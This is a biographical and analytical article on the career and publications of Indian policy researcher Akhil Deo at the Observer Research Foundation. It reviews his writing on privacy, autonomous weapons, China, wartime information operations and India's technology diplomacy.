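# Akhil Deo: Career and Published Work on Technology and Foreign Policy

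## Education, positions and co-authors: what is documented

Akhil Deo is an Indian policy researcher who has written mostly on China, but also on data protection, autonomous weapons and wartime information. He is a former Junior Fellow of the Observer Research Foundation (ORF), a public policy think tank in New Delhi. In September 2020 he was a candidate for the Master of International Affairs at the Hertie School, a private graduate school of governance in Berlin. His dated publications run from July 2017 to June 2021. ORF published most of them. The longest is *Pax Sinica*, a 2019 book on China under Xi Jinping that he wrote with ORF's president, Samir Saran.

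Almost everything public about Deo's career comes from author notes, the two or three lines a publisher prints beside a writer's name. These are good evidence of the title someone held when the note was written but poor evidence of when a job began or ended, and publishers rarely correct them later. Two notes still list Deo at ORF years after he left.

### ORF and what it publishes

ORF dates from 1990. In the front matter of Ray and Deo (2020), *Priorities for a Technology Foreign Policy for India*, ORF says it aims to influence Indian policy through research and events. It has offices in Delhi, Kolkata and Mumbai, and lists further locations in the Middle East and America.

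Junior fellow is one of the lower research ranks at ORF, which also has associate fellows, fellows and visiting senior fellows. Most of them belong to a particular programme or centre. ORF's staff notes list people's subjects but not their duties, so what a junior fellow does has to be inferred from examples. Bedavyasa Mohanty, a lawyer who held the same rank, worked on cyber security and internet governance, according to Lawfare's *Bedavyasa Mohanty*. Trisha Ray was a junior fellow when she and Deo wrote their 2020 paper, on which she is named first. Junior fellows evidently publish on national policy under their own names.

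ORF's contributor page for him, *Akhil Deo*, lists 25 items by type. Fourteen are commentaries, short opinion articles usually about the news. Nine more are similar pieces in a series called Expert Speak, including one on the 2017 standoff between Indian and Chinese troops on the Doklam plateau and another on a Chinese summit about the Belt and Road Initiative, Beijing's programme of building infrastructure abroad.

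The remaining two are long-form works. An issue brief addresses a policy question and usually recommends a response. Ray and Deo's brief, number 403 in its series, has twelve pages of text followed by endnotes and offers advice to a new technology division in India's foreign ministry. An occasional paper has more room for analysis. *Xi Dreams* (Saran and Deo, 2018), number 155 in that series, has a section on Chinese domestic politics that runs from page 6 to page 11.

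The figure of 25 overstates how much he wrote, because at least two of the five entries in Hindi or Marathi are translations of English articles elsewhere in the list.

### From research assistant to former fellow

The earliest dated record linking Deo to ORF is the Doklam article of 7 July 2017. He may have joined the staff before or after that month, since ORF publishes outside contributors and continued to publish Deo after he left.

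Deo's first documented title is Research Assistant at ORF, given in the author note to *Xi Dreams*, which he wrote with Saran in May 2018. The note lists his interests as foreign policy, the governance of cities and cyberspace, civil liberties, sustainable development, and the effects of future technologies on society.

Deo was a Junior Fellow by the time he and Saran published *Pax Sinica*. The author note from Rupa, the publisher, gives him that title and lists only two interests: India's foreign policy and the social impact of emerging technologies. ORF used the same title in its programme for the launch, *Discussion with Hon'ble EAM Subrahmanyam Jaishankar*. Deo introduced the book that evening, before Saran interviewed Jaishankar, India's external affairs minister.

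Neither document establishes when Deo was promoted. The launch programme has no year, and the date on Rupa's web page, February 2025, doesn't help to date the promotion. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, dates the book to 2019 in *Dr Samir Saran*. Deo therefore became a Junior Fellow after May 2018 and very probably before the end of 2019.

In the author note of September 2020, Ray and Deo describe him as "a former Junior Fellow with ORF's Technology and Media Initiative" and as a Master of International Affairs candidate at Hertie. This note is the clearest evidence that he had left ORF, and it deserves the most weight because it is the only one with a date, a unit and a degree programme.

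ORF's contributor page agrees with this in its biographical sentence, which states that Deo "was Junior Fellow at ORF". A heading just above still lists Junior Fellow as his current position, but it must be a leftover. The page's list of interests also looks old, since it repeats the 2018 list almost word for word, but omits foreign policy. It is a poor guide to what he mostly wrote about. Of his 25 titles, 15 are about China, its leader or the Belt and Road, and only one carries ORF's urbanisation tag.

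A third note, in the Hertie student magazine The Governance Post, also describes him as a master's candidate and a former Junior Fellow. It adds that at ORF he studied security in the Indo-Pacific (the Indian Ocean and the western Pacific) and the effects of emerging technologies on culture, society and geopolitics. The note is undated, but its wording indicates that it was written during his studies and after his time at ORF. This is consistent with the 2020 brief but doesn't make the dates more precise.

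So he left ORF between the book's publication in 2019 and September 2020. His other publications from those months do not narrow this range. ORF lists three articles that he and Saran wrote between April and July 2020, but gives no affiliation. The World Economic Forum's *Akhil Deo* page has an extract from the book, dated 19 January 2020, but no biography. It is also unclear when he started at Hertie, since a candidate in September 2020 could have arrived that month or a year earlier.

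### The Technology and Media Initiative and its other names

Biographies of other ORF researchers mention a Cyber Initiative and a Technology Initiative. These were probably earlier names for Deo's unit, but no ORF statement confirms this.

The best clue is the career of Arun Mohan Sukumar, a lawyer who later wrote a book chapter with Deo. He headed ORF's "Technology Initiative" between 2015 and 2019, according to Founding Fuel's *Arun Mohan Sukumar*. But an April 2017 biography on the blog Indian Foreign Policy Today called him head of the "Cyber Security and Internet Governance Initiative". The blog is anonymous and a weak source, although the biography is laid out like a staff profile. Either Sukumar ran two units at once or, more plausibly, one unit had two names. Mohanty's "Cyber Initiative", which worked on cyber security and internet governance, looks like the same unit under a shortened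 name.

The link to the Technology and Media Initiative is weaker. It rests on similar names and subject matter, and on timing, since the new name appears in 2020, after Sukumar's tenure. ORF may have renamed the unit or merged it with another. Ray and Deo may also have used the unit's September 2020 name even though it was called something else when Deo worked there. ORF's current list of programmes includes a Centre for Security, Strategy and Technology but no Technology and Media Initiative, so the names have clearly changed over time.

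### Co-authors

Samir Saran is Deo's most frequent co-author. He is ORF's president, curates the Raisina Dialogue, its annual conference on geopolitics, and founded CyFy, its conference on cyber security and internet governance. ORF credits him and Deo on nine of the 25 entries, from *Xi Dreams* in May 2018 to the translations of June 2021, and the two also wrote *Pax Sinica*. Four of the nine entries date from after September 2020, so the collaboration continued after Deo's job ended.

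Trisha Ray was a Junior Fellow with the Technology and Media Initiative in September 2020, the same rank and unit Deo had left. The issue brief is the only work on ORF's list that names both of them.

Sukumar's documented work with Deo is a chapter on Chinese interference in India's digital spaces and politics, published in an Oxford University Press volume in June 2021. By then both men had left their ORF posts. Sukumar is now an assistant professor of international relations at Ashoka University, which lists the chapter among his publications on its page *Arun Sukumar*.

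None of the notes shows that Saran or Sukumar supervised Deo, although Saran ran the institution and Sukumar may well have headed the unit where Deo worked. A shared byline is not evidence of supervision.

Deo may have had other co-authors. On ORF's contributor page, nine entries from July 2017 to July 2018 have a dividing line before Deo's name with nothing in front of it. On jointly written pieces, the same line separates two names. A departed colleague's name could have been removed, or the web page could have a fault, so the page does not show that Deo wrote those nine articles alone.

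### Missing records, and a namesake

None of the notes mentions a first degree or gives the exact dates of his time at ORF. The documents show that he was a candidate for the master's at Hertie, but no graduation record or alumni profile that identifies him has been found. No professional page that can be linked to him through ORF or Hertie lists a job after his studies.

Deo's last dated work is from June 2021, when the Oxford chapter and his final ORF articles appeared within about a week of each other. ORF published his issue brief with Ray in September 2020, though its website dates the brief to May 2023.

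Searches for Akhil Deo's later career also turn up Sahil Deo, a different person with the same surname who has an ORF affiliation, studied at Hertie and works on technology policy. ORF's *Sahil Deo* page lists him as a non-resident fellow and a co-founder of CPC Analytics, a policy consultancy in Pune and Berlin. The Hertie School reports, in an article about his work on India's COVID-19 vaccine rollout, that he first moved to Berlin in 2012 for a Master of Public Policy and was later a doctoral researcher at the school. Akhil Deo was a candidate for a different degree, in International Affairs, in 2020.

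## Writing from 2017 to 2019: privacy, autonomous weapons and China

On 24 August 2017 the Supreme Court of India decided *Puttaswamy v Union of India*, its main ruling on privacy. ORF lists a commentary by Deo dated the following day, "How the right to privacy judgement will and won't impact India's data protection regime".

### The privacy commentary

Nine judges held unanimously that India's Constitution protects privacy as part of the right to life and liberty, so the state needs a law, a legitimate aim and proportionate means to intrude on it. Tomlinson (2017) explains in *Case Law, India* that the case grew out of a challenge to Aadhaar, a biometric identity database in which more than a billion Indians had registered.

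Searches have found no copy of Deo's commentary on the judgement, so it is unknown which effects he expected and which he ruled out. The commentary is the only item on the list with privacy in its title. The Observer Research Foundation files five others under "Privacy & Data Protection", but four have China in the title and the fifth is called "Asia's emerging geopolitical faultlines", so the tag doesn't show how much he wrote on data. His documented proposals on data date from 2020.

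India had no general data protection statute in 2017. Parliament passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act in 2023. The Act lets the government exempt its own agencies on grounds such as public order and the security of the state. JURIST's *India's Data Protection Act Is More About the Processing of Personal Data* (2023) criticises these grounds as vague. Some private companies can also be exempt from certain duties, including giving people notice when asking for consent.

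The Act is now before the Supreme Court. According to *India* (2026), a statement by the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders (RSF), the petitions concern whether the right to privacy can justify limits on journalism and on citizens' access to official information. The court first heard them on 23 March 2026 and set the next hearing for 13 May. That hearing was postponed, according to Naavi's Podcast, whose presenters counted 364 days until the Act became fully operative, which would be in May 2027.

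### Autonomous weapons

ORF dates "Why autonomous weapons should not be banned" to 16 December 2017. Once activated, lethal autonomous weapons can select and attack targets with little or no human intervention. A month earlier, governments had held their first formal talks on these weapons in Geneva. They met as a Group of Governmental Experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts particular kinds of arms. The Wire reported at the time that the lack of a working definition held the talks back. Brazil thought there was enough support for a legal or political instrument, while countries that already had partly autonomous weapons refused to endorse a ban.

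The title shows which side Deo took in that dispute. It doesn't show why, and no copy of the text has surfaced.

The Observer Research Foundation had published a detailed argument on the same side a year and a half before, in *Command and Ctrl* (2016), an issue brief by Mohanty, the lawyer who held the same rank as Deo. Mohanty first argues that governments can't control the development of these weapons. The machine-learning methods behind them also have civilian uses, and engineers add autonomy in small steps, so it is hard to identify which technology has military potential. Negotiators also need years to agree on a rule, and computing advances faster than that. He concluded that governments should regulate how armies use the weapons and leave development alone.

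He also wanted the rules to be based on lethality rather than autonomy. The US Navy has used the Phalanx gun since 1978, and it can find, track and shoot down incoming missiles by itself. The German army's Mantis does much the same against projectiles fired at a base. Mohanty accepted both systems because they defend against objects, but he worried that armies might soon routinely give such systems assault roles.

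Mohanty treated the legality of a weapon and the legality of its use as separate questions. The Geneva Conventions' first Additional Protocol prohibits weapons that by their nature cause unnecessary suffering, and he thought an autonomous weapon with carefully set limits could pass that test. The rules on conduct are harder to satisfy. An attacker must distinguish civilians from combatants and must call off an attack if the target turns out not to be military, which is difficult once a machine has fired. Mohanty thought autonomous weapons could operate freely at sea and in the air, where there are few civilians, but that using them in cities might often be unlawful. He called for new international rules on their use and an agreed definition of "meaningful human control".

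His advice to India was more hawkish. India has stronger conventional forces than Pakistan, and he expected Pakistan to seek autonomous weapons from China to close the gap. He therefore argued that India should build its own, drawing on technology companies such as Infosys, and import what it lacked from the United States.

Two of Mohanty's concessions weaken the case. He grants that once a country has these weapons, it may be difficult to confine them to particular battlefields, but rules on use depend on confining them. He also reports the view that firing takes very little of the time in an attack, so automating it would save almost no time. If that is right, an army could automate surveillance and damage assessment, leave the decision to fire with a person, and lose little by accepting a ban.

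Other arguments against a ban appear in *Future of Autonomous Weapons*, a study note from Shankar IAS Parliament, a company that coaches candidates for India's civil service examinations. The note summarises an article in the newspaper Mint that followed one of the expert group's meetings, but it gives neither the article's author nor its headline, so the arguments cannot be attributed to Deo from the note alone. They are still worth answering because they make up much of the case that any opponent of a ban had to make.

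One argument is that autonomous weapons would not make war more likely. It holds that politics, geography and history drive states to fight, and that the weapons might deter aggression by increasing an aggressor's likely losses. This covers only wars that governments choose to start. Campaigners also worry about accidental escalation, and the Future of Life Institute's *10 reasons why autonomous weapons must be stopped* warns that systems acting at great speed and scale could cause it.

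The Mint piece also makes a legal argument that autonomous weapons might eventually learn to tell soldiers from civilians, which biological and nuclear weapons can't do. The scholarly article *Banning Autonomous Weapons* disputes that machines would follow the rules more closely than people do. The Mint argument is also inconsistent. It holds that nobody can yet define what to ban because there are no working prototypes, but that same ignorance should weaken its confidence about how lawfully the finished weapons could behave.

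Opponents also argue that a ban would be futile because the civilian technology will spread anyway and the great powers will ignore a treaty. A reply in The Wire to an earlier defence of the weapons cites the bans on biological weapons and blinding lasers as successes. Even where states have broken or refused to join a ban, as with landmines and chemical weapons, stigma has reduced the weapons' use. The laser ban is the closest precedent, because states agreed to it before any army had put the weapon into service. A ban also doesn't have to cover civilian research. In its response to 16 objections to a ban, Human Rights Watch (2016) called for a binding prohibition on fully autonomous weapons, not on artificial intelligence.

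The great powers' refusal is harder to answer. According to the study note, no member of the UN Security Council was willing to consider a ban. A treaty without the United States, Russia and China would leave out the states best able to build the weapons, and if India joined, it would give up weapons that China could keep. Stigma might eventually restrain those states, but India could not rely on that when planning its defence.

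India's official policy has stayed on this side of the debate. In December 2023 India voted against a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Understanding the Global Debate on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024). It prefers the Geneva expert group, which works by consensus, so a few states can delay the rest. Critics such as Human Rights Watch say that states developing the weapons have done so. The Carnegie paper also reports that the UN Secretary-General and the Red Cross have called for a treaty by 2026. As of May 2025 India was promoting flexible, voluntary commitments to human accountability and the laws of war, according to *India and the Global LAWS Debates*, from IDSA, a defence think tank in New Delhi. Independent Indian analysts have reached a similar view. The Takshashila Institution's *A Proposed Stance for India on LAWS*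 (2025) considers an outright ban unlikely and recommends guidelines for responsible use.

### Lawfare, solar power and the missing names

Deo's early writing on China is easier to judge because two of the articles are available in full. *Standoff on the Doklam plateau* (Observer Research Foundation, 2017) is about "lawfare", the use or misuse of law in place of military force. During the standoff, China relied on an 1890 treaty with Britain to claim sovereignty over the disputed territory. Deo saw this as part of a pattern. He wrote that in the South China Sea, China had built up land to pre-empt other countries' legal claims, then passed domestic laws to support its own. He thought India had been naive in such contests, especially in 2003, when it recognised the Tibet Autonomous Region as Chinese territory.

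He suggested that India fight back by similar means. It could colour Tibet differently on official maps, or restrict Chinese imports under the national security exception in world trade rules.

Deo defines lawfare so broadly in this article that almost any legal step by a rival qualifies. He includes island-building, export limits and Pakistan's use of arbitration under the Indus Waters Treaty, although the treaty itself provides for arbitration. His trade proposal is weaker still, because he considers what import restrictions would cost China but not what they would cost India.

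Deo wrote an article on solar power for the inauguration of the International Solar Alliance, an India-led partnership of 121 countries. ThePrint published it as *It should worry India that China wants to be the undisputed renewable growth leader*, and ORF republished it on 20 March 2018. Chinese manufacturers made about 60 per cent of the world's solar cells, while modules made in India met less than 10 per cent of Indian demand. Cheap Chinese exports were forcing Indian manufacturers to close, but they had also helped cut world panel prices by nearly 80 per cent between 2008 and 2013. Import restrictions would have protected those manufacturers but made India's solar programme more expensive.

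Deo worried that China would use this dominance for political ends. He cited its suspension of rare earth exports in 2010, including exports to Japan after a maritime dispute. India needed nearly $125 billion to meet its renewable energy targets while its banks were in crisis. He warned that unless India sorted out its domestic policy, trade disputes and finance, it risked giving China "a veto over India's energy security".

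China could slow India's building of new solar capacity, which is a serious power, but "veto" is too strong a word for it. Deo compares solar power with coal, which supported British dominance, and oil, which supported American dominance. But a country that loses its oil supply soon runs out of fuel, while a solar panel keeps producing electricity regardless of who made it.

An empty space before Deo's name in ORF's list does not necessarily mean that a co-author's name is missing. The solar article is one of the nine entries with such a space, and ThePrint's author note names only Deo, as a research assistant. The Doklam article is another of the nine, and its contributor box also names only Deo, but this is weaker evidence because ORF's website could have lost a name there too.

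It is unclear whether the other seven had a co-author. They are the privacy and weapons commentaries, "Cities, not nation states, are likely to script the next age" (16 October 2017), "Asia's emerging geopolitical faultlines" (1 December 2017), "India's challenge to China" (25 January 2018), "No zero-sum games" (19 July 2018) and a commentary of 27 February 2018 whose title calls it "myopic" to sort events in the region into "pro-China" and "pro-India".

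ORF dates "Trumping China's leadership in the fourth industrial revolution" to 14 November 2018 and lists Deo as its only author.

### "Fog of War"

In February 2019, after a terrorist attack in Pulwama in Indian-administered Kashmir, Indian aircraft bombed a target at Balakot in Pakistan. The two air forces then clashed, and Pakistan captured an Indian pilot. Deo's "Fog of War: A first glimpse of wartime information operations", which the Observer Research Foundation published on 1 March, deals with the competing efforts to shape what the public believed about these events. He argued that the events gave India its first experience of information operations in wartime, and he identified four methods.

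Pakistani accounts spread false claims about the fighting, including that the bombs had fallen on a different place with a similar name, much closer to the Line of Control that divides Kashmir. Prime Minister Imran Khan presented India as responsible for the escalation, and the hashtag #SayNoToWar soon trended in both countries. Pakistani parties also quoted an Indian politician who had said the strikes would help his party win elections. The fourth method was to deepen India's political divisions, though Deo wrote only that Pakistan "may attempt" this.

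He was just as critical of the Indian government. It took more than seven hours to issue a statement on the Balakot strikes and more than five to confirm the air clashes and the pilot's capture. It then offered little public evidence for its version of events. Deo wanted any official review of the strikes to cover information as well as combat, and he wanted India to prepare to run its own information operations.

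The evidence that these were operations is thin. Deo concedes that they looked "largely organic and independent of any centralised control", which makes them closer to the usual talk during a crisis than to a campaign. Quoting a politician's real words may be propaganda, but it is not misinformation. Deo also lists Pakistan's denial of India's casualty figures among the false claims, although the independent reports he cites, from Reuters, Al Jazeera and the Atlantic Council's digital forensics lab, supported Pakistan's denial by suggesting that few or no militants had died.

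Deo's warning that artificial intelligence could produce realistic fake videos and sow confusion in wartime has held up better. When India and Pakistan fought again in May 2025, AI-assisted images circulated alongside old footage and video game clips, as International Policy Digest describes, and senior officials sometimes amplified the falsehoods. In *A Live-Streamed Crisis*, Neog also treats control of the narrative as a central concern of that conflict. However, much of the 2025 material was crude and spread because social media platforms rewarded it. That fits Deo's concession about organic spread better than his portrayal of Pakistan as the organiser.

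### From "Xi dreams" to *Pax Sinica*

Deo's largest project in these years was his work with Saran on China. ORF published their occasional paper, "Xi dreams: A roadmap for Pax-Sinica", on 17 May 2018. *Pax Sinica*, Latin for "Chinese peace", refers to an international order under Chinese dominance, on the model of the Pax Romana. Deo and Saran used the phrase again in the title of their 2019 book, *Pax Sinica: Implications for the Indian Dawn*.

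Anita Inder Singh, a founding professor of the Centre for Peace and Conflict Resolution in New Delhi, reviewed the book for the newspaper Business Standard. In her review, *India's China destiny*, she describes it as an account of how China under Xi Jinping has changed its dealings with Asia and the world. Saran and Deo single out the launch of the Belt and Road Initiative in 2013, the creation of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in 2014 and the Doklam standoff in 2017. They expect China and Russia to stop short of a formal alliance, because the two are rivals as well as partners against American dominance.

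Singh treats the Belt and Road as the clearest sign of Chinese influence, a Communist Party goal that now extends into Europe. She wishes the book said where Chinese money in Europe goes. According to her figures, only about 10 per cent of it reaches Eastern Europe, and the rest goes to rich West European democracies allied with the United States.

In the book, Saran and Deo urge India to overcome its history of protectionism and learn to use trade, economic partnerships and domestic regulation to advance its interests and maintain a rules-based order. They also urge it to practise at home the values it professes abroad. They hope India can then bring East and West together and offer developing countries arrangements that are "inclusive and democratic".

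Singh mainly objects that they "take at face value New Delhi's line" about India's role in the world. Saran's interview with the foreign minister at the launch might encourage that suspicion, but it isn't evidence about the text. Singh's better evidence is that they seem to accept official forecasts that India will become the world's third-largest economy, even though they also say India will need decades to catch up with China.

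Those two claims are compatible, because a country can have the world's third-largest economy and still be far behind the second. Singh herself credits Saran and Deo with warning that an Indian definition of this century's norms is "not inevitable", so the book does not simply repeat the government's line. Deo had been blunter in the solar article, where he wrote that India's global aspirations "are often at odds with domestic realities".

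The objection is stronger against the book's optimism about India's influence. If India can't match China's wealth or military power for decades, it needs another way to shape the rules, and trade is one of the main tools Saran and Deo propose. Singh points out that India was absent from Asia's multilateral trade agreements. Saran and Deo recognize the obstacle when they warn about protectionism, but their hopes for India depend on a government willing to remove it.

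## Writing in 2020 and 2021: technology diplomacy and foreign interference

In *Pax Sinica*, Saran and Deo had urged India to help write international rules. In September 2020, Deo and Trisha Ray wrote "Priorities for a Technology Foreign Policy for India", an issue brief advising the office that would have to do this for technology. That office was the New, Emerging and Strategic Technologies (NEST) division, which India's Ministry of External Affairs had announced on 1 January that year.

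### Why India created the NEST division

In *New and Emerging Strategic Technologies Division* (2020), a short answer to a question in parliament, the ministry said that NEST would conduct technology diplomacy, deal with the legal and foreign policy aspects of new technologies, and help India take a more active part in global forums, but it did not name any country or company.

Ray and Deo thought the reason was "arguably" Huawei, the Chinese company hoping to supply India's 5G mobile networks. They cite no source for this, but the timing fits. The announcement came days after the government let all equipment makers join its 5G trials, according to IndBiz's *MEA sets up NEST unit to focus on tech diplomacy* (2020). The worry about Huawei also matches the foreign minister Jaishankar's argument that a technology can become strategic because of who uses it, reported in Business Insider India's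 *India's foreign minister explains why the MEA needs a separate division*.

Ray and Deo saw the decision as part of a wider trend they call techno-nationalism, in which governments tie a country's technological capacity to its national identity, often through protectionism, appeals to self-reliance or the use of technology exports as a weapon. The United States and China led the trend. India was exposed because it wanted a $1 trillion digital economy by 2025 while Chinese investors were, in their judgement, the largest actors in its technology industry.

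### China, export controls and data

By September 2020 India had banned nearly 200 Chinese apps and their clones, had required government approval for all direct investment from China, and seemed likely to keep Huawei out of 5G. Ray and Deo shared the worry behind these measures. They thought China's industrial policy and cyber security laws had arguably turned its technology companies into an extension of its intelligence services.

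They objected that the government had justified the ban by citing national security in general terms, with no cost-benefit analysis, and had not publicly attributed any specific harm to the Communist Party or a Chinese company. They also believed it had banned the apps mainly in response to Chinese aggression in the Himalayas. They wanted India to keep attracting Chinese investment, close only the markets where security was at stake, and use law and regulation to obtain technology and know-how. The last idea is awkward, since they also listed forced technology transfer among the dangers of Chinese investment.

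Two months earlier, Deo had contributed to a harsher column, *Resisting Chinese encroachment* (Saran, 2020). In it, Saran welcomed the first ban, on 59 apps, and wanted Huawei shut out of 5G. He also wanted India to use the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, an international initiative on the responsible use of AI, to "compete with and contain China". ORF's website lists Saran as the author and Deo as a "contributor", as it does for their other two columns of 2020, so Deo's share of the argument is unclear.

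Saran does allege a specific harm, writing that India's security establishment found a Chinese-owned browser filtering news during the Doklam standoff. But he doesn't weigh what India would lose in a break with China. He lists ways Beijing could retaliate, such as withholding electronics and pharmaceutical ingredients, and concludes that this power should motivate India. Someone can support a ban and still want the government to justify it properly, but Saran's column would not meet the standard that Ray and Deo set for the government.

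Ray and Deo feared that export controls aimed at China would also hurt India. In January 2020 the United States restricted exports of software for geospatial imagery, and in May it stopped chip suppliers in other countries from selling to Huawei if they used American technology. Western governments had once used export control groups to deny India missile and nuclear technology, but that precedent is weaker than it seems because India joined two of those groups in 2017 and 2018 and has grown closer to Washington. Ray and Deo concede that the United States might never use the new controls against Indian companies, so they recommended only that NEST work out the likely effects.

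Governments were starting to write rules for cross-border data flows into trade agreements, and India had mostly not taken part. It refused to endorse the G20's proposal on data flows and obstructed a 2017 meeting on e-commerce at the World Trade Organization. Ray and Deo accepted India's claim that such rules should take account of poorer countries' interests, but they thought the real problem was at home, where ministries, businesses and civil society disagreed about what data is. The government had variously called it a personal right, a public good and a national resource.

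These definitions lead to different policies. If data is a personal right, the individual should decide who may use it. If it is a public good, it should be shared widely, and if it is a national resource, the state might keep it inside its borders. A negotiator who holds all three views can't say which foreign demands India should accept. Ray and Deo warned that India risked isolation because many developing countries did not share its "data nationalism".

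But they never say which definition India should choose, or whether it should sign the agreements it was avoiding. Deo's published position on data governance is therefore that India should be consistent, which supporters of either open data flows or strict localisation could accept. India's 2023 data protection Act has since given personal data its own statute, but the other two ideas of data remain unsettled.

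### Artificial intelligence and technical standards

Ray and Deo thought India usually made technology policy in reaction to events. Their main example is AI, where they call the government "a straggler" in producing a national strategy, though they give no date or comparison. Indian companies had moved faster and ranked behind only American and Chinese ones as early adopters. Ray and Deo also describe India as a giant in data labelling, the tagging of examples that AI systems learn from. Their evidence is that one leading company, iMerit, had revenue of $6.58 million in 2018, which is weak support for the claim.

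To build up the domestic industry, which they called "IndiaTech", they recommended partnerships with trusted countries, simpler rules for starting a company and lower taxes on early investors. India already had an agreement with Japan on AI and robotics. They also noticed that officials were keen to capture the data of Indians who used foreign platforms but had given little thought to what India would do with it.

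Technical standards are the least familiar part of the brief and probably the most useful. A standard specifies how equipment must work so that products from different makers are compatible. Switching is expensive once manufacturers have built to a standard, so whoever writes it gains a lasting advantage. Standards can also reflect political choices. Ray and Deo point to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, where Chinese companies were shaping facial recognition standards with little regard for human rights. India had no strategy for competing to set standards.

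India's record on diplomatic norms was no better. It belonged to both UN processes on state behaviour in cyberspace but had contributed nothing substantial to either. It had signed the Christchurch Call, on extremist content online, but not the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, and had not publicly explained why. Ray and Deo also wanted the Indian delegation to build momentum in the Geneva talks on lethal autonomous weapons. They took no position on a ban, which Deo had opposed in 2017.

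### How NEST should work, and what has happened since

Other departments already had their own foreign contacts. The Department of Biotechnology alone coordinated partnerships with more than 20 countries. Ray and Deo therefore proposed that NEST become a "nodal agency", the office that connects all this work. It would need enough officers, a database of what each ministry was doing, and help from departments with staff and money to spare. IndBiz had already reported in January that the ministry planned a nodal role for NEST.

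On paper, NEST now has much of it. Its duties include coordinating India's positions in technology negotiations and dealing with other ministries and state governments, according to the Ministry of External Affairs' *About NEST*. But its newsletter *Tech-Pulse* (2025) shows that in February 2025 a joint secretary ran the division, below a special secretary and a secretary, which is not a strong position for settling disputes between ministries.

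In the brief, Ray and Deo found it inexplicable that NEST answered to the Secretary for Economic Relations, alongside divisions for trade and development aid, when its work overlapped with that of the cyber diplomacy, information technology and disarmament divisions. A chart that the Ministry of External Affairs updated on 13 May 2026 still places NEST under that secretary and those three divisions under the Foreign Secretary, and it assigns NEST and cyber diplomacy to different junior ministers.

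Ray and Deo also wanted the government to map India's dependence on foreign technology. In 2017 Chinese investment in India was $8 billion by China's official figures but $2 billion by India's, and a government can't restrict a rival's investment precisely without knowing how large it is. Ray and Deo contrasted India's blanket approval rule with the US-China trade war, in which Washington aimed tariffs at the industries in Beijing's "Made in China 2025" plan and Beijing aimed its own at President Trump's supporters.

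There is little sign that India has made such a map. The Ministry of External Affairs' *Frequently Asked Questions on New, Emerging and Strategic Technologies*, from about 2025, answers a question about supply-chain risk by listing manufacturing incentives and foreign partnerships, but mentions no survey of dependencies.

The partnerships have multiplied, much as Ray and Deo hoped. The ministry lists technology agreements or dialogues with the United States, Britain, the European Union, Germany and Japan, among others. India has also become more prominent in AI diplomacy, hosting the Global Partnership's summit in New Delhi in 2023 and serving as its lead chair for 2024. In February 2026 it held the India AI Impact Summit, which appears in NEST's *TechPulse NEST Newsletter February 2026* (2026). According to *Tech Pulse*, the electronics ministry's AI programme issued the invitations to the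 summit's competitions, so NEST still shares this work with that ministry.

Ray and Deo also proposed "third way" diplomacy. Many Asian and African countries wanted new technology without siding with Washington or Beijing, and they thought India could provide it. Their example was IndiaStack, a set of Indian software tools for digital services that had attracted interest from the Philippines, Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia. India later used its G20 presidency to promote a framework for digital public infrastructure, a similar offer on a larger scale. Third-way diplomacy is hard to combine with the July column's aim of using an AI partnership to contain China, because if India joined one side's coalition, it would have less to offer governments that want to avoid both.

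Finally, Ray and Deo wanted India to be more active in forums where governments write norms, to define what it meant by "cyber sovereignty", and to keep talking to like-minded countries between formal sessions. The ministry now reports active participation at the ITU, the World Trade Organization and the OECD, but it names no technical standard that India has changed. The ministry is also describing its own work, and its account doesn't show that the brief influenced any of these decisions.

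### Chinese interference in Indian politics

The brief was about India's dependence on Chinese technology. In *The Specter of Chinese Interference*, Sukumar and Deo (2021) ask what China could do with that technology during an Indian election. Their chapter is on pages 117 to 137 of *Defending Democracies*, the Oxford volume edited by Duncan Hollis and Jens David Ohlin.

They do not formally define interference. They leave out attacks on voting machines and electoral rolls and concentrate on disinformation and other "influence operations" aimed at politics, but also cover newspaper supplements, sponsored trips and investment in politicians' home districts. It would have helped to separate open activities, such as a government buying newspaper space under its own name, from fake accounts, which deceive voters about who is speaking.

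China's older methods were mostly meant to improve its image. Its state newspaper China Daily placed paid supplements in major newspapers in at least 30 countries, and its state broadcaster gave free material to nearly 1,700 media organisations. Sukumar and Deo argue that around 2017 China began to copy Russia's more aggressive tactics. Accounts that Twitter and Facebook traced to China attacked an exiled dissident and then, in 2019, protesters in Hong Kong. In Taiwan, disinformation targeted President Tsai Ing-wen before the 2020 election. Sukumar and Deo call this perhaps the only reported case of Chinese election interference, but acknowledge that the evidence of Beijing's role was circumstantial.

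India offered plenty of opportunity for foreign interference. Its political parties run "IT cells", teams that spread propaganda online with the help of volunteers, who by some reports number more than a million at a time. Shortly before the 2019 general election, Facebook removed around 700 pages and accounts linked to the two main parties, the BJP and Congress. Chinese apps also grew from 18 of the 100 most downloaded apps in India's Google Play store in 2017 to 44 a year later. By the end of 2019, TikTok had reached more than a third of Indian smartphone users.

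Sukumar and Deo were especially worried about small towns and the countryside, where Chinese apps offered news and entertainment in many Indian languages. National media and security agencies paid little attention to what people there were reading, and foreign watchdogs often couldn't read the languages.

They identify three ways China might interfere. It could inflame religious and ethnic divisions, protect its investments by cultivating politicians in particular states, or try to defeat a national candidate who campaigned against it.

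Their evidence for the first is weak. Zhao Lijian, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, followed a fake account in the name of an Omani princess, one of several run from Pakistan to anger Hindus and Muslims. He also followed a Pakistani group that had reportedly created an anti-Indian hashtag. But Sukumar and Deo acknowledge that there was no evidence that Chinese actors had amplified the material. The chapter has firmer evidence about Iran, whose network produced nearly 4,000 tweets in Hindi. This shows that a foreign state could run such a campaign in India, but it isn't evidence that China did.

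The evidence on investment mostly shows Indian politicians courting China. The chief minister of Andhra Pradesh lobbied for a port city in his state to join the Belt and Road, and won a Chinese mining deal for a district where his party had lost. Sukumar and Deo compare this with Chinese projects in the home constituency of Sri Lanka's leader Mahinda Rajapaksa. But in Andhra Pradesh the chief minister seems to have taken the initiative, and the deal was reportedly unplanned.

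They put Chinese investment in India at a conservative $8 billion over three years. Saran (2020), in *Great Wall for China?*, had cited the same Brookings India study for at least $8 billion over six years, and Ray and Deo gave $8 billion as China's official count in 2017. These inconsistent figures support the brief's complaint about bad data more than the chapter's claim that investment was rising rapidly.

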